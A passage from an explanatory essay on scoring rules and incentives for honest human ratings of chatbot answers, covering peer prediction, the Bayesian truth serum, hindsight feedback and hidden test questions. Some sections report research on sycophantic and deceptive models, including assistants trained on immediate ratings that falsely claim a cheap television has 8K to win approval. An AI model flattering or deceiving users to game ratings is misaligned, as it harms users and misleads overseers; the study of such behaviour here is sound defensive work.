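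A change in the opposite direction came two weeks later, when Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, which rank chatbots using reward models trained on millions of users' preferences. These rankings measure predicted approval directly, since no person has to read the answers.

### Sincere users and second-guessing companies

ChatGPT's users and Arena's voters mostly pick the response they like best, rather than guessing what others will pick as in Keynes's beauty contest. The companies choose which models to put in front of them. The weight r that users and voters place on matching others' judgments is probably close to zero, unlike that of a paid rater, whose reviewer may reject the work. Telling users to be more honest would therefore do little to fix the problem.

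Someone who clicks thumbs-up reacts to a single answer and may never learn that a better one was possible, whereas an Arena voter sees two answers side by side, which makes a missing fact or an unearned compliment easier to notice. But A/B tests can also include side-by-side comparisons, and HH still did well.

If a company assigns users to chatbot versions at random, an A/B test can show that one version caused more approval than another. Arena's random pairing of models allows a similar comparison. But neither procedure shows whether flattery, length or the training signal caused the difference. Style control tries to separate such factors afterwards by statistical adjustment, which LMSYS acknowledged provides only observational evidence. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials, for example by varying an answer's length or formatting while keeping its content the same.

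The equivalent test for GPT-4o would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the thumbs signal. Since OpenAI suspected that several changes had worked together, it would need to train a model for every combination of them, or eight models for three changes. Even then, OpenAI couldn't tell from the clicks whether users had believed the flattery or merely enjoyed it. To find out, it could ask some of them a day later whether the answer had been right.

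## Scoring rules that reward honest ratings without an answer key

Companies can pay raters for correct ratings only when they have an answer key, and they mostly need ratings where no key exists. They can still base pay on how raters' answers compare with one another. Paying raters to agree encourages them to predict each other's ratings instead of reporting their own judgment, but since the early 2000s economists have designed other comparisons to reward honest ratings.

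### Paying for agreement

The ESP game is an online game that has produced labels for more than 100 million images. Two players see the same picture, separately type words that describe it, and score points when both type the same word. A player who recognizes a woodcock may therefore type "bird" in case the other player doesn't know the species.

Waggoner and Chen (2014) prove in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that when two players are rewarded for agreeing, there is always an equilibrium in which both answer from their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on. Two raters can both see that the ocean answer is confident and well written, and each knows the other sees it. But they don't have common knowledge that air scatters blue light unless each knows the other has learned it.

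Raters who try to predict each other's ratings can do even worse. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, adapted here to ratings, two raters say whether answer A or answer B is better, and earn money only if they agree. A is better in 40% of pairs (type 1). B is better in type 2 (35% of pairs) and type 3 (25%). The first rater recognizes type 1 and so always knows which answer is better. The second rater recognizes type 3 but can't tell types 1 and 2 apart.

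An honest second rater says A for types 1 and 2, because A is better in 53% of them. When the first rater sees that B is better, there is a 58% chance that the pair is type 2, for which the second rater will say A. The first rater therefore earns more by always saying A. Once the first rater does this, the second also earns more by always saying A. Both then say A even for type 3, where they know that B is better, and they are wrong for 60% of all pairs.

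Numerical estimates are safer, but most preference data consists of choices. If raters lose money according to the squared distance between their estimates, the same kind of reasoning does lead to the common-knowledge answer, much as beliefs in the two-rater model converge on the shared cue.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no rule based only on comparing reports is guaranteed to elicit more than common knowledge, unless its designer assumes something about what raters know. The rules below can reward private opinions because they rely on such assumptions.

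### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the first of these rules, called peer prediction, in 2005. It assumes that a rater's opinion is evidence about what another rater will think. The rule converts each report into a forecast of another rater's report, then pays the rater who made it according to the forecast's accuracy.

For example, suppose half of a chatbot's answers are sound and half are flawed. A careful rater has a 70% chance of approving of a sound answer and a 20% chance of approving of a flawed one. A rater who approves of an answer should put the chance that a second rater approves of it at 59%, and a rater who disapproves should put that chance at 34%. If the company knows these figures, it can treat the first rater's report of approval as a 59% forecast that the second rater will approve, and a report of disapproval as a 34% forecast. It pays the first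 rater the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second rater's report, plus a constant to keep payments positive.

Without the constant, a rater who approves of an answer expects a score of −0.68 for saying so and −0.81 for lying. A rater who disapproves expects −0.64 for honesty and −0.77 for lying. Raters therefore expect to score best by being honest when their colleague is honest, even if they expect to be in the minority on some answers.

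The company rarely knows such figures, though, and honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If every rater disapproves of everything, each earns log(0.66) = −0.41, more than the honest average of −0.66. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) state in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that the honest equilibrium typically isn't the one with the highest expected pay. Waggoner and Chen show that practically every rule without an answer key has some equilibrium in which the reports contain no information.

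### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist Dražen Prelec had published a rule for which the company doesn't need to know how common each opinion is. His Bayesian truth serum asks raters instead. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of raters will give each answer. The rater then earns the sum of two scores:

- Information score = log(actual share giving the rater's answer / predicted share)
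- Prediction score = the sum, over all answers, of actual share × log(rater's predicted share / actual share)

The predicted share in the information score is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose 30% of raters choose the scattering answer and 70% choose the ocean answer, but everyone had predicted 20% and 80%. Choosing scattering gets an information score of log(30/20) = 0.41, and choosing the ocean answer gets log(70/80) = −0.13. Everyone also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction. The rule rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so a minority answer can score higher than the majority's.

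Raters don't know the result in advance, so they need some reason to expect their own view to be more common than predicted. Suppose they all start out thinking it equally likely that 10% or 30% of raters understand scattering. A rater who understands it should treat their own knowledge as evidence for 30%, which raises their average estimate to 25%. A rater who believes the ocean story should predict 19%. Both expect scattering to be the minority view, but the first expects it to be more common than most people predict.

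That difference is enough to give honest answers the higher expected score in a large group. The rater who understands scattering expects an information score of 0.12 for the scattering answer and −0.07 for the ocean answer. The rater who believes the ocean story expects 0.01 for the ocean answer and −0.20 for the scattering answer. If the company paid for agreement instead, the rater who understands scattering would choose the ocean answer, because it has a 75% chance of matching a colleague's.

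This result assumes that raters share the same starting beliefs and treat their own opinion as a typical sample of everyone's. An expert may have good reason not to, since a physicist who knows that physics training is rare would learn nothing about other raters from their own knowledge. In the example, that physicist would expect to score −0.14 for choosing scattering and −0.01 for choosing the ocean answer, so the rule would reward the physicist for giving the wrong answer. The result also requires a large enough group, and the required size depends on beliefs that the company can't observe.

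In principle, the truth serum can cancel the effect of a shared cue. If raters correctly predict how many others will choose an answer for its confident tone, choosing that answer earns no bonus for those votes. But Cornand and Heinemann's players underestimated how useful shared information was for predicting their partners. If raters made the same mistake, the confident answer would be more popular than they had predicted, and the truth serum would reward them for choosing it.

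The truth serum at least gives raters little reason to conspire. If everyone chooses the ocean answer and predicts that everyone will, each rater earns log(1) = 0. With the two scores weighted equally, payments across the group always add up to zero, so honest raters also average zero. Coordinating therefore leaves their average pay unchanged, though it saves them the work of reading.

### Comparing raters on several tasks

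Asking raters for predictions takes time, so later rules use their answers to many items instead. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these rules, including the peer truth serum, which pays a rater for matching another rater and divides the payment by the share of raters who usually give that answer. If 20% usually choose scattering and 80% choose the ocean answer, a match on scattering pays 1/0.2 = 5, while a match on the ocean answer pays 1/0.8 = 1.25.

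The table compares a rater's expected payments in the earlier example, assuming that everyone else is honest.

| Rule | Understands scattering, chooses scattering | Understands scattering, chooses ocean | Believes ocean story, chooses scattering | Believes ocean story, chooses ocean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for agreement | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
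| Bayesian truth serum, information score | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.20 | 0.01 |

Paying raters for agreement leads them all to choose the ocean answer, while both serums lead them all to report what they think. The peer truth serum only requires that people who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do. But it is easier to exploit, because if all the raters chose scattering, they would earn 5 each until the company updated its estimate of how common that answer was.

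The other rule, correlated agreement, discourages this kind of blanket answer. When there are two possible answers, a rater gains a point for matching a colleague on the same item and loses a point if their answer to that item matches the colleague's answer to a different one. Raters who always choose the first answer match each other in both comparisons, so their gains and losses cancel.

Correlated agreement doesn't discourage raters from following a cue that changes from item to item. Suppose the earlier raters' private readings pick the better answer 80% of the time, and the better answer and the more confident one each come first half the time. Two honest raters agree 68% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so they average 0.18 points. Two raters who always choose the more confident answer agree every time on the same item and 50% of the time on different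 items, so they average 0.50. The usual proofs don't cover this case because they assume that a rater observes nothing about an item except the opinion the company wants. That assumption might easily fail, as with Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's students, who could coordinate on an essay's length.

A rule can also fail because of how companies turn scores into pay. Most proofs assume that raters care only about their average score, but many employers pay a bonus only above a cutoff. Under the peer truth serum, an honest rater in the example has a 5% chance per item of winning the large payment for matching on scattering, while a rater who always chooses scattering has a 20% chance. Always choosing scattering lowers the average payment, but a rater who needs a few large payments to reach the cutoff may still do it. A crowdworker who has to keep a 99% approval rate faces a similar cutoff.

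Zhang and colleagues consider paying raters with lottery tickets, so that a higher score gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Every rater who wants the prize then has a reason to maximize their average score. But the lottery adds noise, which makes it harder to tell careful raters from careless ones.

### Trials with people

Economists have proposed more than 25 such rules, but few trials have tested whether the rules make people more honest, and the evidence is generally weak.

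In one of the earliest trials, and one of the most relevant to annotation, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers to do a content analysis task. These included warnings that someone would review the work, a personal appeal with a photo, rewards for accuracy and penalties for disagreement. The researchers named "two clear front-runners", the Bayesian truth serum and a financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers, in a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). Social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect.

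The penalty's success is evidence that paying for agreement can improve ratings. In the two-rater model, wanting to agree makes raters read less carefully, but the model assumes that raters are also rewarded for being right. Workers without that reward may not read at all, and a penalty for disagreement gives them a reason to read if they expect others to. The penalty should help least when most people would get the answer wrong, as with the ocean story.

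*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested the peer truth serum on this harder problem, in which many workers make the same mistake, and reported that bonuses based on the rule corrected workers' biases and increased accuracy by up to 80%. That was the largest improvement across a set of experiments, so the typical improvement was presumably smaller.

Surveys instead test whether people will admit to things they would rather hide. In an anonymous 2012 survey, John and colleagues asked psychologists whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. The truth-serum group admitted to more of them than a control group did. Few people would falsely confess to such things, so the extra admissions were probably honest. A rater choosing between two chatbot answers has less to be embarrassed about, and the survey doesn't show whether the rule would make that rater more honest.

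### The candy experiment

The most direct test of whether people settle on honesty is less encouraging. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues recruited 1,988 US workers on Mechanical Turk for a game about children collecting Halloween candy. Each house gives out M&M's and gummy bears. M&M's make up 20% of the candy in one type of house and 70% in the other. The two types are equally common, and players don't know which one they are visiting. Each player secretly gets one candy, then can claim to have either kind. A clown who can't check the claims pays each player based on how the players' claims compare.

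The researchers tried four versions of peer prediction, each of which made honesty an equilibrium. Participants played 20 or 30 rounds in groups of three or four. They couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of the other players' claims. Every player had passed a quiz on the rules and could see the full payment table.

| Version | Average pay per round if everyone is honest | Pay if everyone makes the same claim | Games that ended with everyone making the same claim | Games that ended with everyone honest |
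|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | about 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80, and not an equilibrium | – | none |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

In the first version, players found the most profitable claim and stuck to it. In the second, both claims paid the same, and many groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Players who start out honest could drift this way by noticing which claim appears more often and beginning to match it.

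Gao and colleagues designed the last two versions to discourage identical claims. That worked, but it didn't make players honest. In the third version, more than half of the players used a strategy close to random guessing, possibly because they couldn't work out what to do.

In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds were honest throughout, compared with 15–20% in the first, third and fourth versions. The researchers conclude that peer prediction may do harm when answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically.

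This comparison exaggerates the danger for annotation in some ways. People in the fifth version had no partners to watch, so the payment rule wasn't the only difference. The instructions also presented any claim as acceptable, whereas raters usually think of a false rating as bad work. Looking at a candy takes no effort, but reading two long answers carefully does, and flat pay gives a tired rater no reason to do it. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to jobs where honest work takes more effort.

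### Understanding the rule or trusting it

The candy players understood their payments well enough to exploit them, and nobody had told them that honesty paid best. The truth serum is much harder to exploit by calculation because a rater's pay depends on everyone's predictions. Workers in Shaw, Horton and Chen's trial and psychologists in the survey are unlikely to have worked out that honesty was an equilibrium. They may have been more careful because the researchers asked them to think about other people's answers, or because they believed a promise that honest answers would earn more.

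None of these trials can tell these explanations apart. Researchers could try to do so by paying three groups of raters under the same truth serum but telling each group something different. The first would get the formula with worked examples, the second would hear only that honest answers earn the most on average, and the third would hear only that a bonus was available. All three would also predict other raters' answers. A fourth group would make the same predictions for flat pay, to show the effect of thinking about others without a bonus. If the second group did as well as the first, raters wouldn't need to understand the rule.

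The trial would have to last for weeks because raters' trust may fade over that time. Raters on a long project can compare their bonuses and learn what pays. If the physicist from the earlier example discovered that choosing scattering had cost them money, the company's assurance would no longer persuade them, and it would also have been false.

### The truth serum as a training reward

An AI model can replace the raters, and training can adapt it to a scoring rule that is never described to it. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum to train SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, to stop giving in to users.

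The researchers wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions and added a user's opinion to each. During training, the model answered each question 64 times, each time also guessing what percentage of people would say "true". The researchers used the truth serum to score the 64 responses against one another, without an answer key, then adjusted the model towards the responses that scored above the group's average.

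The model was tested on 100 questions it hadn't seen, each asked with and without the user's opinion. Including the opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of questions before training and 4% afterwards. After training, accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the opinion was included and fell by 2 percentage points when it wasn't.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, an answer that copies the user scores lower on average than one that reports the model's own belief. Their proof assumes the responses behave like those of people who each have a private opinion and try to maximize their score. The proof doesn't show that training will make the model less sycophantic, so they tested each part of the reward and several rival rules. The table gives changes in percentage points.

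| Reward | Answers that changed under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers, using a key | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum with a fixed budget | 0 | −5 |

The information score failed when used alone because nothing rewarded the model for predicting accurately. An answer can look surprisingly common just because the predictions are bad, and the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly everything. Even the full truth serum can reward sycophancy until the predictions improve. In four of the five runs that used some version of the serum, sycophancy rose temporarily early in training.

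The success of the prediction score is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have helped, since the model was told it would earn a reward for answers that were more common than expected. The model may also have tended to predict more accurately when it gave the majority answer. The researchers didn't test either idea. If the prompt did help, the model improved partly because of what it was told, as people may have in the earlier trials.

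The robust truth serum has a stronger theoretical guarantee than the original, because it makes honesty an equilibrium in groups as small as three. But it rewards agreement with no bonus for rare answers, and it didn't reduce sycophancy. Both rules that include the bonus did reduce it when used in full. The researchers therefore conjecture that the bonus reduces sycophancy. They acknowledge that the robust rule may instead have failed because it was noisier, since it compares each response with only one or two others instead of all 64.

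The main result also didn't carry over well to other models. On the same test, sycophancy rose by 1 to 3 points in Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. It fell by 9 points in Phi-3, but only in a version the researchers chose by hand after their automatic procedure picked one that always gave the same answer regardless of what the user said. In a separate test where a user pushed back over five turns, all five models held their position longer after training, and the improvement was statistically significant in three.

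Ordinary training on correct answers worked at least as well as the truth serum where an answer key existed. A simple method that taught SmolLM3 to give the right answer whatever the user said reduced the share of changed answers from 24% to 1%, with about one-eightieth of the compute. The truth serum is therefore most useful where nobody has the answers, but the researchers could measure its accuracy only on questions with known answers. They ran each version only once.

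### Peer prediction between models

Sixty-four responses from one model share most of that model's errors. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, developed a version of peer prediction that can compare different models and works on long written answers. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is

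log P(first model's answer, given the second's) − log P(first model's answer).

If reading the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 2% to 6%, the second model scores log(3) = 1.10. A misleading answer should make the expert's estimate worse and so earn a low score. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is correct.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge restored less.

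In peer prediction, small experts were better than large ones at detecting deception by a much stronger model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out a hard answer alone, so it relies more on the answer it reads, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more. Models asked to judge answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger.

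A larger expert could make the scores misleading. In a test on individual answers, scores from a 0.5-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, while those from a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. A company with a capable judge that it trusts would probably do better to have it judge answers directly.

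How well the method worked also depended on the subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where popular misconceptions are likely to cause trouble.

Most of these experiments included more honest models than deceptive ones. The deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones when at least two of the four models were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters. Results were better with a smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues prove that no single model gains by deceiving honest ones, and they leave collusion as an open problem.

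### When most respondents are wrong

A majority that honestly believes the ocean story can cause the same trouble as a majority of deceivers, because one ocean answer helps predict another. Rewarding honesty doesn't correct this, since the truth serum in the earlier example rightly rewards people who believe the ocean story for saying so. Mytsyk and colleagues likewise say that their trained model moves towards what it already believes. If that belief were wrong, training would preserve the error.

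Predictions can sometimes help a company find the right answer. One method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it. For example, it chooses scattering if 30% of people choose that answer but people predicted 20% on average. The evidence that this works for AI models is mixed. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Goel, in which surprisingly likely answers were more truthful on a test of common misconceptions. They also cite a 2026 paper by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy and could amplify shared misconceptions.

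The method works only if people who know the right answer also know how few others do. Suppose the 30% of raters who understand scattering predict that 90% of raters will choose it, while the other 70% of raters predict that 19% will. The average prediction is then about 40%, so fewer raters choose scattering than predicted, and the method selects the ocean answer even though every rater was honest.

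## Ways to tie ratings to outcomes or careful judgment

Peer prediction compares raters' answers only with one another, so it can't correct a mistake that most raters share. A company can instead compare the ratings with something more reliable, such as a known answer or the verdict of someone who has had time to check. It can also change what raters see and do before they choose.

### Predicting a careful panel

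Reciprocal scoring openly rewards forecasters for predicting other people's answers to questions that nobody can settle in time, such as how many lives a policy would save. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose splitting forecasters into separate groups and paying each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast.

They explain the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. The forecasters could settle on any of the three answers, since anyone who then gave a different one would lose the prize.

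Now suppose that Anna always does the serious modeling, that the others know someone in the group does, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, 500 million. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modeling too and giving that answer. Karger and colleagues call this the only equilibrium, though strictly there is another in which Bob and Charlie both give up, since neither can win the prize alone.

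Karger and colleagues add that one such forecaster would be enough even among a million, but that depends on the all-or-nothing prize. In practice, they recommend paying forecasters for closeness to a median, and one careful forecaster hardly moves the median of fifty careless ones. Under that rule, forecasters have to expect most of the other group to work carefully.

In the formal model behind the method, as in the two-rater model, forecasters want both to be right and to match the others. But each has only an independent private reading, with no shared cue. Their best guess of the truth is therefore also their best guess of the others' average, so they report their own readings however much the prize rewards matching. A bigger prize also gives them more reason to work carefully. If all the forecasters can also see a misleading cue, matching distorts their answers again.

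In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers, such as the number of new COVID-19 cases or the price of oil on June 30. They randomly assigned the 1,284 people in the final analysis to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another competed for $100 prizes for coming closest to a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. In the control group, the researchers drew the winners at random.

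On a standardized error scale (lower is better), people predicting the panel had a median score of −0.52, compared with −0.53 for those rewarded for accuracy and −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers also scored the range of values people thought likely, those predicting the panel did slightly worse than those rewarded for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61).

Matching led to the truth here because participants were predicting experts rather than one another. The experts were competing for accuracy prizes and had no reason to match anyone, much like the careful checker in the two-rater model.

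In a second study, the groups did predict each other. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 COVID-19 policies, including two bundles, would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but the prize rewarded agreement. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* warns that forecasters could reproduce the findings of the leading paper on the subject by looking it up. If both teams did this, they would agree with each other.

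The teams' baseline forecasts of total deaths could be checked against later events, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died by late September. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

Forecasters also have reason to ignore what they alone know. Someone who has read a useful article in a rare language gains nothing by using it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the team misses it only 0.5% of the time. Raters usually work alone, though, and a rater who knows why the sky is blue gains nothing by using that knowledge if the other raters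 don't have it. Astral Codex Ten notes that strong forecasters who expect weak answers from the rest will give weak answers too.

A rating project could use the safer version and pay raters to predict a small expert panel's judgments. Raters would then rely less on any cue they expect the panel to ignore, but the method would take up the experts' time. Raters would also have reason to study the panel's tastes, and friends on opposite sides of a mutual contest could agree on their answers.

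### Judging after the consequences

Users usually rate a chatbot before they know how its advice will turn out, so their rating depends partly on a prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the chatbot can influence that prediction. They propose hindsight feedback, in which people rate the conversation after seeing how the advice turned out.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the shop's chatbot says this, the customer buys nothing and gains 0. If it falsely claims that a cheap model has 8K, the customer may see a 90% chance that the purchase is worth 1 and a 10% chance that it is worth −1. The expected benefit is 0.8, so the customer rates the lie higher than the honest answer. After the television arrives, the customer knows that the purchase was worth −1, and the honest answer looks better.

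Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A larger Llama model played the customers and simulated what happened next. When the simulated customers gave ratings immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to them fell below zero. When they gave ratings only after learning whether the purchase met their needs, both rose.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with the finished chatbots. Each participant gave one rating before and one after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

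| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating in hindsight (1–5) | Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company relying on immediate ratings would have considered the two chatbots about equally good. However, the purchases had an unusually clear standard of success. People who didn't buy got no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of a good purchase could still get a high rating.

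Waiting for real consequences can be slow or dangerous, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. They argue that a simulator's mistakes give the chatbot no incentive to mislead users as long as the simulator has no access to the conversation, because the chatbot then can't influence the simulator. But the simulator still needs accurate information. If it treats the ocean story as true, it will predict that a student who repeats the story in an exam gets full marks.

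Training a simulator on people's comparisons could make it less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model whose estimates of a hazard were off by 2.4 percentage points. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situation, while training on actual outcomes moved at most 1.4 points.

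Real consequences are easier to observe in software, where a reviewer can use the product. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compares models trained on different kinds of feedback about interfaces. Models trained on feedback from using the interfaces generally completed more tasks than the original models. The results suggest that using an interface gives more helpful feedback than reading its code.

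Hindsight makes raters less swayed by a confident tone because a bad result exposes the mistake. Hindsight doesn't help when a mistake has no visible result, and most people who believe the ocean story will never be harmed by it. Results also depend on luck. *JudgmentBench* gives the example of a strong legal brief that fails because the facts are bad. A rater who judges a result on a user's behalf still has to guess how much the user would mind it.

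### Hidden questions with known answers

Companies can also mix questions they already know the answers to into a rater's ordinary work. Every such question uses time that the rater could have spent on a new one. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, work out the best balance when a company uses the known answers to correct each worker's bias. If r workers answer each new question and each worker also answers k known ones, the expected squared error is proportional to

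(1/r) × (1 + 1/k).

The best number of questions with known answers is roughly the square root of the total each worker answers, which comes to 9 out of 100 or 19 out of 400. A company needs fewer if it also estimates workers' biases from their answers to the new questions. But the formula assumes that a worker's bias is the same on every item, like a habit of scoring everything too high. A liking for confident prose affects only some items, so the correction would miss it.

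Using the known questions to decide pay requires more of them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend between a few tens and a hundred. Raters adjust their effort to the test, and the more precisely it measures effort, the more safely they can aim just above the pass mark. If effort were fixed, the randomness in who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n, but because raters adjust, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 questions to 100 therefore reduces it by a little more than half.

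Questions with known answers also need answers that are nearly certain, and they must look like the other questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues tested this with 90 annotators, some of whom got realistic questions while others got obvious checks such as "Please select the first option." Mistakes on the realistic questions were a better sign of poor work elsewhere than mistakes on the obvious checks. The experiment supports using realistic questions to find careful raters, but not the claim that they make raters more careful.

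To find suitable questions with little effort, Liu, Cai and colleagues choose the pairs about which a reward model is most certain, and suggest that experts then check them. This check is important because a reward model trained on raters who like confident prose will be most certain about pairs in which the confident answer wins. Without it, a rater who follows the tone would pass easily.

A better test would use pairs in which the more confident answer is worse half the time and better the other half. On 20 pairs, a rater who always picks the more confident answer gets exactly 10 right. A careful reader who is right 80% of the time has a 91% chance of getting at least 14, so a pass mark of 14 would separate them well. The test could balance length in the same way, but its designers have to think of each cue in advance.

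Companies can also tell raters how they did. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues compared five standard ways of improving work on Mechanical Turk, where people drew boxes around faces in pictures (*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, 2021). Only giving workers questions with known answers, and feedback on how they did, raised quality. The best version tested workers at the start and throughout, gave warnings and bonuses based on the results, and raised accuracy by 7.5% over ordinary work. Higher pay for harder pictures, bonuses, splitting up the task and having workers improve one another's boxes did not raise quality.

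A question about where a face is has a factual answer. If a known question instead asks which of two poems is better, feedback teaches raters the taste of whoever wrote the answer key. Raters might carry that lesson into later work, as players in Cornand and Heinemann's experiment briefly did after practicing matching. Raters can also recognize and share questions from a small pool, so a company has to keep writing new ones.

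A trusted evaluator can check some of the ratings, so nobody has to prepare questions in advance. Gao and colleagues compare two schemes in which students grade one another's essays and a teaching assistant checks some of them. In the simpler scheme, students earn a reward for matching the assistant on the checked essays and a fixed reward for the rest. The other scheme uses peer prediction for the unchecked essays. They prove that the simpler scheme needs fewer checks than any applicable peer-prediction rule they knew of.

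The earlier example with two answers shows why. Careful reading raises a rater's chance of picking the better answer from 60% to 80%. Suppose it takes effort worth 10 cents, and a correct choice earns $2 when an evaluator who is always right checks it. If unchecked choices earn flat pay, reading is worthwhile once the evaluator checks 25% of all choices. If unchecked choices instead earn $2 for agreeing with a colleague, and the colleagues all follow the confident tone, a careful reader agrees with them only 56% of the time. The evaluator has to check about 77% of all choices before reading is worthwhile.

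Expert checks are expensive, though, so peer prediction may still be worth using where they are scarce. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) offers a way to compare the costs of the two methods. It measures a peer-prediction rule's performance as the share of tasks an expert would have to check to match it.

These methods work poorly for questions of taste. When careful people split evenly between two answers, a rater's choice doesn't show whether they thought about it or picked at random. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore leave such pairs out of their test, so it doesn't check the kind of judgment that preference data is often meant to collect.

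### Rating before seeing other people's views

Hiding other people's ratings is one of the easiest precautions. *When Sheep Shop* (2018) compares beers that happened to get a very high first rating on one website and a very low one on another. The next rating was half a standard deviation higher on the site with the high first rating, and the difference was still noticeable after 20 or more ratings.

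Discussion seems to do less harm when people have already formed a view. Reviewers for ICML, a machine-learning conference, assess papers independently before discussing them. In 2020, researchers arranged for a more favorable reviewer to open the discussion of some papers and a less favorable one to open others. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) reports no significant difference in acceptance rates between the two groups. Reviewers tended to move towards the average of their first opinions, whoever spoke first.

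The trial had no group that skipped the independent reviews, so the reviewers might have resisted the first speaker even without them. Because the reviewers moved towards the average, a rating project should also keep the scores people gave before a discussion, since later scores show less of how much they disagreed.

Raters who work independently can't see each other's scores, but they can still be swayed by the same cues in the answer and by any incentive to agree. If they know they will have to defend their scores in a meeting, they can start guessing their colleagues' views beforehand.

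### Criteria, reasons or a direct choice

Asking raters to score an answer item by item should make them less likely to reward a vague impression of quality. *JudgmentBench* compares this approach with a direct choice between two answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 do 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality by asking for more or less depth, precision and nuance. Fifty-one practicing lawyers then scored each answer against a list of criteria written by legal experts for some tasks, and compared answers in pairs for others.

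| Measure | Criteria | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead (ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average correlation with the intended ranking | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

Answers of different quality got the same score in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. When the scores differed, the better answer more often got the higher one, so a more discriminating list of criteria might have done much better.

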